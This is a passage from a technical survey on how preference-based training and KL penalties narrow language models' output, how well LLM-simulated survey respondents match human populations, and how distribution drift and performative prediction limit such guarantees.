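
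This is an example of a general result. Halpern and colleagues explain that, given unlimited comparisons and the freedom to give each answer any score, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative. The score comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule that favours compromises few people strongly dislike over answers that divide people.

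The scores in a real reward model cannot be set independently, because the model calculates all of them with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a fitted reward model that is linear in fixed features can score one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. With standard fitting, adding several paraphrases of one reply to the comparisons can also change the scores and the total probability of that kind of reply.

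A single reward also loses the connections between one person's preferences. Suppose the 60% of people who like formal replies also like short ones, while the 40% who like friendly replies also like long ones. A developer who asks about style and length separately, and trains with β = 1 from an even base model, gets a model that matches the 60/40 split on each. But if the model chooses style and length independently, 48% of its replies are either formal and long or friendly and short, which nobody wants.

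The scores do not even show how strongly people feel. With one comparison per person, as in the left/right example, a population that is indifferent produces the same scores as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of annotator, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

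### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the developer wants the model to do when people disagree. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their example is whether a city should have more car-free streets, where 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

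- **Distributional pluralism** means that the model gives each answer as often as people in a reference population do, here 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.
- **Overton pluralism** means that the model presents the range of views that people actually support. One reply that describes all three positions is enough.
- **Steerable pluralism** means that the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request, such as that of someone who puts access for people with limited mobility first.

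Only distributional pluralism requires coverage of the whole population's answers in the sense used here. If a model achieves it exactly, ψ is 1. Overton pluralism requires every supported view to appear, but not with any particular frequency, so a model could meet it by always writing the same balanced summary. A view held by one person in a thousand might or might not appear, depending on who decides which views count.

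Steerable pluralism requires the model to produce each perspective when someone asks for it. If a request names a group whose members disagree, and the developer wants the answers to reflect that disagreement, coverage matters again within the group.

Distributional pluralism also requires the developer to choose which population the model should match. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall 50/50 split, but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

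### Rewards that keep disagreement

In 2024, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning follows the Borda rule when it ignores differences between annotators. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) treat this result as evidence that developers adopt a voting rule without intending to. Siththaranjan and colleagues also introduced *distributional preference learning*, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that people may disagree about the answer. But a separate range for each answer does not show which high scores come from the same people, so it cannot show, for example, that people who like formal replies also like short ones.

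*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward functions. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that favour the first equals the share of people who do. For the 60/40 split, three functions could favour formal replies and two could favour friendly ones. The developer could train one model on each function and preserve the split by choosing among the five models at random.

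The paper proves that a set of at most a constant times 1/ε reward functions can achieve an average calibration error of ε, and that a developer can learn such a set from a limited number of comparisons. It also proves that a set without extreme outliers can remain nearly calibrated. This is convenient for most purposes but a weakness for rare preferences, because leaving out a group that makes up 0.1% of people changes the share who prefer either response in a pair by only about 0.1 percentage points. Calibration on pairs also does not determine whether the three functions that favour formal replies are the same three that favour short ones.

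Other methods aim to maximize people's average satisfaction. Their failure is usually measured by *distortion*, which is the average satisfaction under the best fixed mix of answers divided by the average satisfaction under the trained model, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that the model does as well as the best fixed mix. In the analysis that Halpern and colleagues describe, *Nash learning from human feedback* has the lowest worst-case distortion. This method looks for a model whose answers people prefer to any rival model's at least half the time, without first learning a reward.

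Nash learning gives a mix of answers when majority preferences form a cycle, such as when most people prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. But when a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives that answer, so if people split 60/40 between two answers, it gives the more popular one 100% of the time.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list that the developer draws up beforehand, even if the groups overlap. Their method can give different answers to members of different groups. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most

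(η/2) × (e^η + 1)/(e^η − 1),

where η measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. The limit is 1.31 at η = 2 and about 5 at η = 10. It rises with η because choices that are more consistent reveal less about how much people care.

In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Guarantees for small groups require a lot of data. With four answers and ten groups, the paper's formula implies that about 240,000 comparisons, each from a different person, would be enough to guarantee that no fixed mix of answers beats the model by a margin of more than 10 percentage points in the population as a whole. The same guarantee for a group that makes up 0.1% of users would take about 240 million.

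A model can also maximize a group's average satisfaction without covering its preferences. If 60% of a group want formal replies, 40% want friendly ones and both feel equally strongly, sending everyone a formal reply gives the highest average satisfaction of any fixed mix of the two. The distortion is 1, but the 40% who want friendly replies never get one.

A more direct approach is to change the objective so that the best model matches a distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides the reward for each outcome by the model's current probability of producing it, so that output becomes proportional to reward. To see why, suppose the training algorithm treats this scaled reward as a fixed number at each step. The average update is then the slope of

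Σ r(x) ln Q(x),

which is highest when Q(x) is proportional to r(x). If r(x) is the share of people who would choose x, this is the same quantity that maximum likelihood maximises, and the best model reproduces those shares.

This removes the pressure towards a single answer, but the developer has to know what share of people would put each answer first, which pairwise comparisons do not generally determine. The algorithm can also only reward answers that it samples, so a model that writes D once in a billion messages would almost never have the chance to learn from it.

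### Changing the penalty

Another possible remedy is to penalise forward KL from the base model instead of reverse KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the objective then splits into a reward term and a term for imitating the base model's own outputs. The imitation term penalises the trained model for dropping something that the base model does.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum under this penalty:

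Q(x) = β Q₀(x)/(λ − r(x)),

where λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table compares the two penalties in the example where A earns 1 and everything else earns 0.

| β | Reverse KL: D too rare by | Forward KL: D too rare by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 6.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.1 | 20,000 times | 11 times |
| 0.05 | 440 million times | 21 times |

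Under forward KL, every answer keeps at least a fraction β/(β + R) of its original probability. This minimum fraction falls roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. But this penalty does not rule out collapse either. The same paper proves that if one strategy outscores every other by at least some gap, the others' combined share is at most β/gap times their combined share in the base model. For the advice line at β = 0.1, the share of non-routine questions falls from 10% to less than 1%.

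Comparing the reverse-KL and forward-KL penalties at the same β also exaggerates the difference between them. A reverse-KL penalty with a β of about 0.402 gives the same model as a forward-KL penalty with β = 0.1. When there are only two levels of reward, either penalty scales the probabilities of all lower-scoring messages by the same factor, so the choice of penalty changes only the size of that factor for a given β. With three or more levels, the two penalties can produce different distributions even at the same average reward.

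In this example, a Jensen–Shannon penalty with β = 0.1 makes D about 900 million times too rare, far worse than reverse KL. As an answer becomes rarer, the pressure to restore it grows only half as fast as it does under reverse KL, so its probability has to fall much further before the penalty balances the reward.

### Experiments on the choice of penalty

Recent experiments disagree about which penalty works best. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics and on writing database queries. With a reverse-KL penalty or none, the models could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. The paper reports better results with forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, both on the first attempt and over several attempts.

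They applied these penalties only to problems that the original model already solved almost every time, and used the reward alone on the harder ones. This differs from what the formulas above assume. On the easier problems, nothing directly opposed the penalty, so even the Jensen–Shannon penalty could keep the model near its original answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, used problems such as finding short routes, which have many valid solutions of varying quality. They trained the model to favour each solution in a generated group in proportion to the exponential of its reward. They describe this as an approximation to forward KL, although they minimised a squared error because it was more stable. The quality score rose from 40.1% with GRPO, a standard training method, to 43.9% on text problems, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on visual ones. The method can preserve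 only solutions that appear in the generated group, so it does not help with solutions that the model has almost stopped producing.

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reverse KL did better than forward KL on five of six tests. Yao and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with each penalty and measured how often it solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the rate was 84.8% with reverse KL and 75.6% with forward KL. Forward KL did better only on AIME25, by 18.9% to 11.8%. They suggest that forward KL kept the model's answers more varied than was useful for mathematics.

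That result depended on implementation details. Subtracting an average value from the penalty during training lowered reverse KL's score on MATH500 to 68.3%, below forward KL's 75.2%.

The choice of reference model in the KL penalty can also matter. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL clearly outperformed reverse KL, but its reference was an adjusted version of the model in training rather than a fixed base model. The paper explains that reverse KL made the model match an imperfect reference too closely, while forward KL only kept it from discarding plausible tokens.

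Of these experiments, the one in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to testing coverage. On an artificial task with several correct answers, it measured how many of them appeared in 64 attempts and how closely their frequencies matched the base model's. Entropy bonuses and forward-KL, reverse-KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties each either reduced accuracy or moved the model further from the original mix of correct answers. The paper's own penalty, which aims to preserve that mix, did better. *ARMOR* (2026) suggests a simpler precaution: training with reverse KL while monitoring forward KL for signs of omissions.

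All these experiments used reasoning or planning tasks with answers a program can check, and none compared a model's output with the preferences of a human population. A mathematics problem needs only one correct solution, so a model that solved every problem by the same method would score 100% in 16 attempts. But an assistant that always gave the majority's preferred reply would fail 40% of people in the 60/40 example.

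## How well current models cover human populations

Researchers can only estimate the true distribution of human behaviour, so they compare a model's output with estimates from surveys and experiments. In a typical study, they give a language model a short profile of each real respondent, ask it the same questions, and pool its answers.

### Measuring the match

The choice of measure determines which errors are visible. Suppose reports of danger (D) make up 0.1% of real messages to the advice line but 5% of a simulator's messages. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of messages, here with base-2 logarithms, is only 0.022 out of a possible 1.

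Chi-square divergence comes in two versions. The first divides by the human share:

Σ (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x).

This is 2.4 for the simulator that overproduces D, nearly all of it from D, but only 0.001 for a simulator that drops D altogether. The other version divides by Q(x), as in the earlier table of f-divergences. It is infinite for the simulator that drops D, but only 0.05 for the one that overproduces it. A poor chi-square score can therefore indicate that a simulator overproduces rare responses or that it omits them, depending on which version a study uses.

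Wasserstein distance suits counts and rating scales because it treats predicting four when the answer is five as a smaller error than predicting one. But the distance can still be small when a model misses rare behaviour, unless that behaviour lies far from everything else.

Researchers also need a baseline to tell whether a score is good. Moon and colleagues build three from human data and simple rules. The *pooled* baseline combines everyone's answers from all conditions of an experiment and predicts that same distribution for each condition. The *average* baseline predicts that everyone in a condition gives that condition's average answer, or its most common one if the answers can't be averaged. The *uniform* baseline makes all answers equally likely. A model that can't beat the pooled baseline has not shown that it captures how behaviour varies between conditions.

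Bang and colleagues also compare two separate samples of real people to estimate the error that even a perfect simulator would have. This error can be considerable in small studies. Two random groups of 52 people from the same population, choosing among three options, differ by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.014.

### An experiment with instant noodles

Moon and colleagues tested ten models on a shopping experiment that their research group ran in South Korea in 2010. The group never released the data, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The 52 participants, all in their twenties, imagined buying a week's groceries under 12 conditions. Each condition put one of four promotions (a coupon, a quantity discount, a free gift or a prize draw) on one of three brands of instant noodles. Participants reported whether they would buy noodles, which brand and how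 many packs. The models received each participant's profile and answered five times per condition.

The table shows the average distance from the human answers, where lower is better.

| Answer | Measure | Best model | Pooled baseline | Average baseline | Uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy or not | Jensen–Shannon | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.209 |
| Brand | Jensen–Shannon | 0.014 | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.109 |
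| Number of packs | Wasserstein | 1.467 | 0.641 | 2.665 | 4.623 |

The models did best on brand choice, where five of the ten beat the pooled baseline. The best one, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored about what we would expect between two groups of 52 real people. But the prompts included each participant's stated preferences, such as 50% for one brand, 30% for another and 20% for the third. The result therefore shows that a model can combine known preferences with a promotion, not that it can predict what young Koreans like.

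No model beat the pooled baseline on the number of packs. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more than twice as far from the human answers as that baseline, and two models did worse than even the average baseline. Moon and colleagues attribute the poor match to a loss of spread. This explanation fits Qwen3-VL-8B, whose average was off by only 0.73 packs although its Wasserstein distance was 1.81. It fits Gemini less well, because its average was off by 1.43 packs. Wasserstein distance can never be smaller than the error in the average, so that error accounts for nearly all of Gemini's distance. For two other models, the published error in the average is larger than the distance, which is impossible if both figures come from the same answers, so the exact values need some caution.

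The pooled baseline is also unusually strong here. It comes from the same 52 people whose answers it predicts, and Moon and colleagues note that the promotions changed those answers only modestly.

Coverage fails most clearly on the simplest question, whether to buy noodles. The published errors imply that people bought them about 95% of the time. Four models always chose to buy, in at least 3,120 answers each. If those answers were independent, the models would decline at most one-fiftieth as often as people do, so the coverage profile would be about 5% at N = 50. Yet these models had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.025, lower than the second-best score for brand choice.

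Asking for explicit reasoning made the match worse. Averaged over all models and questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.264 without reasoning, 0.286 when the model first wrote down assumptions about the shopper, and 0.290 when it did so following a more structured instruction. Moon and colleagues suggest that written reasoning commits the model to one justification and so narrows its answers. The increase in divergence was modest, and changing the profile from prose to a structured list made a bigger difference, lowering the divergence from 0.283 to 0.237.

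### Training on the distribution of human answers

Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so further training on human answers might do better. In a workshop paper, *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tested this on one small model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The first dataset contained 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Jo trained the model on the full distribution of human answers to each question, using log loss, which minimises forward KL divergence.

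The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions that the model had not seen in training. Adjusting the model's *temperature*, a single number that makes all its answer probabilities more even or more concentrated, is much simpler and achieved over half of that improvement, lowering the distance to 0.17. Much of the original error therefore came from how concentrated the probabilities were. But temperature cannot change the order of the answers, so it cannot correct a model that gives the most popular answer less probability than another one.

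The second dataset came from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer open questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." Jo drew 100 answers from the model for each question and grouped those with similar meanings. Before training, the model produced none of the human answers for about 30% of questions. Training reduced this to 20% on new questions and 10% on the training questions. The average total variation on new questions fell only from 0.74 to 0.67.

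These figures partly reflect the way Jo sampled the answers. At each step the model could choose only from its most likely tokens, so all other tokens had a probability of zero. The human data are also incomplete, since the listed answers to the question about reading account for only 98 of the 100 people. The trained model also became less creative on unrelated tasks. Larger models may behave differently.

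### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A researcher can ask a model to answer as one respondent after another, or to state what percentage of people would give each answer. The stated percentages are usually much closer to the human distribution than the simulated answers are.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared the two methods on two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models. It used ten questions from the General Social Survey of Americans and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For each simulated respondent, the model received a demographic profile and gave either a single answer or a probability for every possible answer. On the American questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the pooled results was between 0.056 and 0.090 with single answers, and between 0.011 and 0.023 with probabilities. On the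 international questions, it was between 0.23 and 0.38 with single answers, and about 0.04 to 0.05 with probabilities, except for the smallest model, which mostly failed to produce valid output with probabilities.

This gap can arise when a model gives each respondent's most likely answer. Suppose every respondent has a 70% chance of answering yes. A model that reports 70% yes and 30% no for each respondent gets the pooled result right, but one that gives only the most likely answer has everyone answering yes. Something similar may explain why every respondent in Pew's GPT-5.1 simulation was dissatisfied with the country.

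Random sampling would solve the problem if models sampled answers with the same probabilities that they write out. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) show in *Speak vs. Know* that they often do not. The study compared the percentages that six models wrote out with the probabilities the models assigned to each answer letter. It measured spread as entropy, scaled from 0 (one answer has all the probability) to 1 (all answers are equally likely). Average entropy across three collections of survey questions was 0.75 for people, 0.32 for the answer-letter probabilities and 0.85 for the written percentages.

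In a test of three models on the World Values Survey, the two distributions also differed in their most common answer for 37% of questions. The written percentages were no better overall at identifying the most popular answer, so their advantage was in the shape of the distribution.

A flat distribution can score well even when the model has learned little about the population. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-best match for one model's written percentages, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues point out that opinion in Mongolia was spread almost evenly across the answers, so an almost even guess fits it well. When they mixed the written percentages with the answer probabilities, the entropy came very close to the human level, at 0.73, but the average total variation from human opinion rose from 28.8% to 33.8%.

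For the advice line, the organisation could use a described distribution to decide how many messages of each kind to generate. The organisation would have to name the kinds itself. A model that writes whole percentages would also have to give D either 0% or at least 1%, and even 1% is at least ten times too high.

### Too little variation and too much weight on rare answers

Researchers often criticise simulated respondents for being too similar, yet some studies find that they choose rare answers too often. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in simulations of people who monitor computer networks for attacks. In one experiment, six language models imitated six real experts. The real experts often disagreed, whereas the simulated ones tended towards moderate answers and generic best practice.

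In another experiment, the models generated whole groups of respondents to reproduce a published survey of 20 practitioners. The generated answers matched the survey well by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most models did poorly by chi-square divergence. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models captured the overall shape of the answers but gave too much probability to rare options. The simulator that overproduced D showed the same pattern.

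The two problems can occur in the same set of answers. Suppose that 45% of experts choose 1 on a five-point scale, 40% choose 5, and 5% choose each option in between. A simulator puts 60% of its answers on 3, 15% each on 2 and 4, and 5% each on 1 and 5. Its answers have less than half the spread of the experts' answers. It also gives the middle answer, which is rare because the experts are divided, 12 times as often as they do.

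Coverage also depends on how researchers question the model. Generating a whole group in one response is closer to describing a distribution than to sampling from it, and Liu and colleagues found that models describe distributions as flatter than they are. The same model could therefore overweight rare answers when it describes a group and almost never give them when it answers as one person.

Some of the apparent excess of rare answers may come from the small human sample. If 5% of all practitioners would choose an option, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 respondents will. A model that gives this option its correct 5% then appears to overproduce it, and the chi-square formula divides by zero. A poor chi-square score with so few respondents is therefore weak evidence that a model overproduces rare answers. The models in this study, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are also several generations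 old.

### Which answers go together

A model can match the distribution of answers to every question and still simulate unrealistic individuals, as in the example of people who always turn left or always turn right. Bang and colleagues found a failure of this kind, in which models make opinions on unrelated issues too closely correlated. Party loyalty accounts for much of this excess correlation. In three American surveys, party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers among simulated people as among real people.

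The newest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, was the most extreme, with a spread of opinion within each party that was only 41% of the human level. But it answered all of a person's questions in one response, which may have encouraged consistency, while the other models answered each question separately.

The usual remedies work by making answers more random, so simulated people change their answers too often. When real respondents answered the same questions ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers moved to the other side of the scale. With the usual remedies, between 14.9% and 18.1% of answers from people simulated with the Qwen model did so.

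Bang and colleagues give each simulated person lasting differences from others in the same party: a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values, and specific issues on which the person departs from the party's usual position. They then make each person's answers more consistent and adjust the totals to match published results for each party. With Qwen on one survey, the error in the correlations was 1.65 when simulated people were 90% as consistent as real people, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two human samples. The method had the lowest error in all six combinations of model and survey tested at that level of consistency. It helped less with reactions to news stories. The stories moved real people's opinions by about 0.10 standard deviations, but they moved the opinions of people simulated with Qwen by 0.64 with ordinary profiles and by 0.39 to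 0.48 with the new method.

A method that makes simulated totals more accurate can make the relationships between answers less accurate. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people judged 36 claims about COVID-19. They gave their simulators data from at most 74 respondents and tested them on the rest. One test compared how well real and simulated people distinguished true claims from false ones. Another examined whether this ability had the same relationship with 12 characteristics, such as education and trust in intuition, in both groups.

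| Method | Distance from the human distribution (lower is better) | Agreement on relationships (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with five example respondents, all claims at once | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Prompt without examples, one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Further training, answers as text | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Further training, separate output layer for the ratings | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The first prompt did better than the second on the distribution but much worse on the relationships, which a comparison of distributions alone would miss. The last method did best on both, but its accuracy varied between demographic groups. The two trained versions used the same 74 respondents and the same underlying model, so the amount of human data alone does not determine the result.

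### Differences between groups

Many users of simulated respondents want to compare groups, which requires more than correct totals. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) tested such comparisons on four World Values Survey questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents from five countries into up to 687 groups by characteristics such as age, education and marital status. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and several open ones, some with further training on German or Mexican answers.

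Accuracy within demographic groups had a median of 0.83 out of 1 across 164 tests, but a baseline that predicted the overall human distribution for every group did at least as well in 157 of them.

da Silva and colleagues also checked whether the pairs of groups that differed most in the survey were those that differed most in the simulation. The median score was only 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Sampling noise in the human figures for small groups would lower this score even for a perfect model, but the same groups were large enough for the overall distribution to predict them well.

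Models without the extra training understated the differences between groups in 43 of 52 tests and overstated them in the other nine. The overstated differences rarely matched the human pattern, with only one of the nine tests scoring above 0.1 on that measure. The extra training did not improve the combined score on average, although the Mexican version moved the models' overall answers closer to those of Mexicans.

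Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that models exaggerated the role of identity in people's opinions. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated responses. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

The two studies' results may differ partly because Chen, Zhu and Zheng included each American's party and political views in the profiles they gave the models, which may invite stereotypes more than age or marital status does. The studies also used different measures. The share of variation that a characteristic explains rises both when groups move apart and when people within each group become more alike. Both seem to have happened here, because the models also made the gaps between groups two to four times too large.

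These errors limit how useful a profile can be. Chen, Zhu and Zheng built a lookup table that predicts each person will give the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. No model predicted individuals' answers better than this table. The best model tied with it on the American questions, and on the international questions, single answers from the models were correct 14 to 22 percentage points less often than the table's. A firm that used the simulations to find the group most in favour of something would have chosen the wrong group at least half the time.

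### Behaviour too rare for these tests

None of these results shows how well a model covers behaviour as rare as a report of danger. With 300 respondents, there is a 74% chance that behaviour with a frequency of 0.1% doesn't appear in the human data, and the comparison then favours a model that never produces it.

Larger surveys improve estimates of how often people give rare answers, but estimating how often a model gives them also requires many simulated respondents. The international data that Chen, Zhu and Zheng used contain about 89,000 people per question, so about 89 of them would give an answer with a frequency of 0.1%. That is enough to estimate the frequency with a typical relative error of about 11%. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng simulated only about 100 respondents per question, and a model with the correct frequency would produce the answer at least once in only about one in ten such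 samples.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output instead of sampling, as Jo and Liu and colleagues did. Researchers could combine these probabilities with a survey of 89,000 people to estimate the coverage profile for answers as rare as 0.1%, instead of an average distance that doesn't show how well the model covers them.

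This would still cover only the answers the survey offers. To cover messages that callers write in their own words, the organisation would need a large collection of real and simulated messages and a reliable way to recognise a report of danger.

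## Fixed datasets and changing populations

People change after a developer has collected data about them, and the developer's model may be one of the causes. Suppose the advice line's 1,000 stored messages date from last year. Its simulator could then aim to match any of four distributions:

1. the dataset, which is the mix of messages in storage
2. last year's population, which sent those messages
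3. today's population
4. the future population, once callers have dealt with software that the organisation tested on the simulator

Training fits the model to a fixed dataset, and the guarantees for maximum likelihood cover only the population that the data came from, such as last year's. An organisation using the model usually needs it to represent the current or future population.

### How the errors add up

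Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two distributions is never longer than a route through others. The model's distance from the future population is therefore at most

TV(model, dataset) + TV(dataset, last year) + TV(last year, today) + TV(today, future),

where TV stands for total variation.

Suppose training leaves the model 0.005 away from the dataset. With 1,000 messages of four kinds, sampling error adds about 0.009 on average. Since last year, a new kind of message (E) has also appeared, from callers asking whether a phone call in a relative's voice came from a computer. It makes up 2% of today's messages, which adds 0.02. Once software starts answering callers, the share who ask for a person will rise by three percentage points, which adds 0.03. The total is at most 0.064. Some of these errors may cancel out, but we can't tell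 from the stored messages whether they do. Better training and more messages from last year can reduce only the first two terms, which add up to 0.014.

For pointwise coverage, the constants multiply. If the model produces every kind of message with at least half the frequency it had last year, and every kind was at least a third as common last year as it is today, then the model produces every kind with at least a sixth of its frequency today. For E the second constant is zero, so this argument gives no minimum.

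A large enough sample from last year would contain a rare behaviour such as a report of danger (D), but no sample of any size would contain E, because E did not exist when the organisation collected its data. The model may still produce E if it also learned from other text, such as news articles about imitated voices, but no theorem about the stored messages can guarantee E a share of the output.

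### How much old data to use

When behaviour drifts gradually, the organisation can rely on its most recent messages, but it then has fewer of them. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023) splits the resulting error into two parts. If there are k kinds of message and the estimate uses the latest n, the expected total variation from today's population is at most ½√(k/n) plus the amount of drift since the oldest of those messages. With four kinds, and a population that moves by at most Δ in total variation per message, this gives

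expected error ≤ 1/√n + nΔ.

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where its slope, −1/(2n^(3/2)) + Δ, is zero, which happens at n = (1/(2Δ))^(2/3). The bound there is 1.5 × (2Δ)^(1/3).

If Δ is one in a million, the best n is about 6,300 and the error bound is about 0.019. Using 1,000 messages would raise the bound to 0.033, and using 100,000 would raise it to 0.103. At the best n, complaints (9% of messages) keep a share of about 7% even if the whole error falls on them. Any behaviour below about 2% of messages could be missing altogether, even if the organisation has stored ten million older messages.

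At this Δ, behaviour on a line that receives 100 messages a day can change by up to 3.65 percentage points in a year, and the best window is about two months. A line with 1,000 messages a day and the same yearly change has a Δ one-tenth as large, so its error falls to about 0.009. The error falls slowly as daily data increases because it depends on the cube root of Δ. Δ would have to be about 1.5 in ten billion to bring the bound below the 0.1% frequency of D.

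A better method would not remove this limit. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) describes a matching lower bound, under which every algorithm's worst-case error is at least a constant times (kΔ)^(1/3). For more complex models, *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives the same formula with k replaced by the model class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. If the VC dimension is a million and Δ is one in a million, the formula gives an error of about 1, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee.

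The organisation could try to estimate D's frequency alone, since its sampling error is only about √(0.001/n). The best n is then about 630, and the error is about 0.0019, which is still nearly twice D's frequency because all the drift might be in D. If each message can instead change D's frequency by at most a millionth of its current value, the best n rises to about 63,000 and the error falls to about a fifth of D's frequency. So a useful guarantee for rare behaviour requires an assumption about how that particular behaviour changes, not just a bound on overall drift.

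### Updating the model and asking people again

Online learning updates a model continually as new data arrive and does not require independent draws from a fixed population. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use *no-regret* algorithms. Over time, the average loss of such an algorithm comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight, even if the data change arbitrarily.

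The best fixed model may be a poor standard when people change. If D makes up 0.1% of messages for six months and 0.5% for the next six, the best fixed frequency for the year is 0.3%, which is three times the true frequency in the first half and 60% of it in the second. The no-regret property guarantees only about the same average loss as this fixed model, and even that guarantee requires the organisation to keep collecting new human messages.

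New messages also leave out situations that only the model creates. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. The program is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, but it averages about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it relies on its own previous output, because one mistake leads to others.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), fixes this by asking the expert about the situations that the imitator reaches:

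1. Train an imitator on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

During the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions so that a poor first imitator does not keep ending up in irrelevant situations. At the end, the developer keeps the version that does best on test data.

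Let ε be the rate at which an imitator disagrees with the expert, and T the number of steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. If the developer measures ε only in situations that the expert reaches, the imitator's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If the developer instead measures ε in situations that the imitator reaches, the excess is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert then takes over. For a conversation of 20 turns with ε = 1% and u = 2, these limits are 4 and 0.4. Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning with log loss can also avoid the extra factor of T in an unchanging environment.

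DAgger requires a lot of human effort. With a fixed number of conversations per round, Ross and colleagues' guarantee needs a number of rounds proportional to u²T², though they suggest that a finer analysis might reduce this. In the example, this means about 1,600 conversations, ignoring constants and logarithms. People would have to respond to all 20 turns of each, giving 32,000 answers in total. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator requests human answers only when its hypotheses give different predictions, which can avoid many questions.

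DAgger's guarantee also concerns agreement with an expert rather than coverage. The algorithm learns a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. If 10% of callers ask to speak to a person after an automatic reply, the policy that agrees with callers most often never does. A developer could record many people's answers and train on their frequencies, but the algorithm would still combine old and new answers as if people never changed. What people say they would do may also differ from what they do, and nobody can ask a person in danger to respond to thousands of imaginary situations.

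### When predictions change behaviour

The future population depends on the model itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let P_θ be the population that results when an organisation uses a model with parameters θ. The model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on P_θ, so retraining on data from P_θ would return the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the population it produces.

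Retraining leads to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the population can move, in Wasserstein distance, when the parameters move by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the population moves. Moving the parameters by one unit moves the population by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the parameters that minimize it then move by at most βε/γ. If βε/γ is below 1, each round of retraining changes the parameters less than the one before.

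When the condition fails, retraining may never converge. If an app predicts that a road will be busy, drivers may avoid it and leave it empty. The app, retrained on that outcome, then predicts an empty road, and drivers fill it. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar abstract example in which the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

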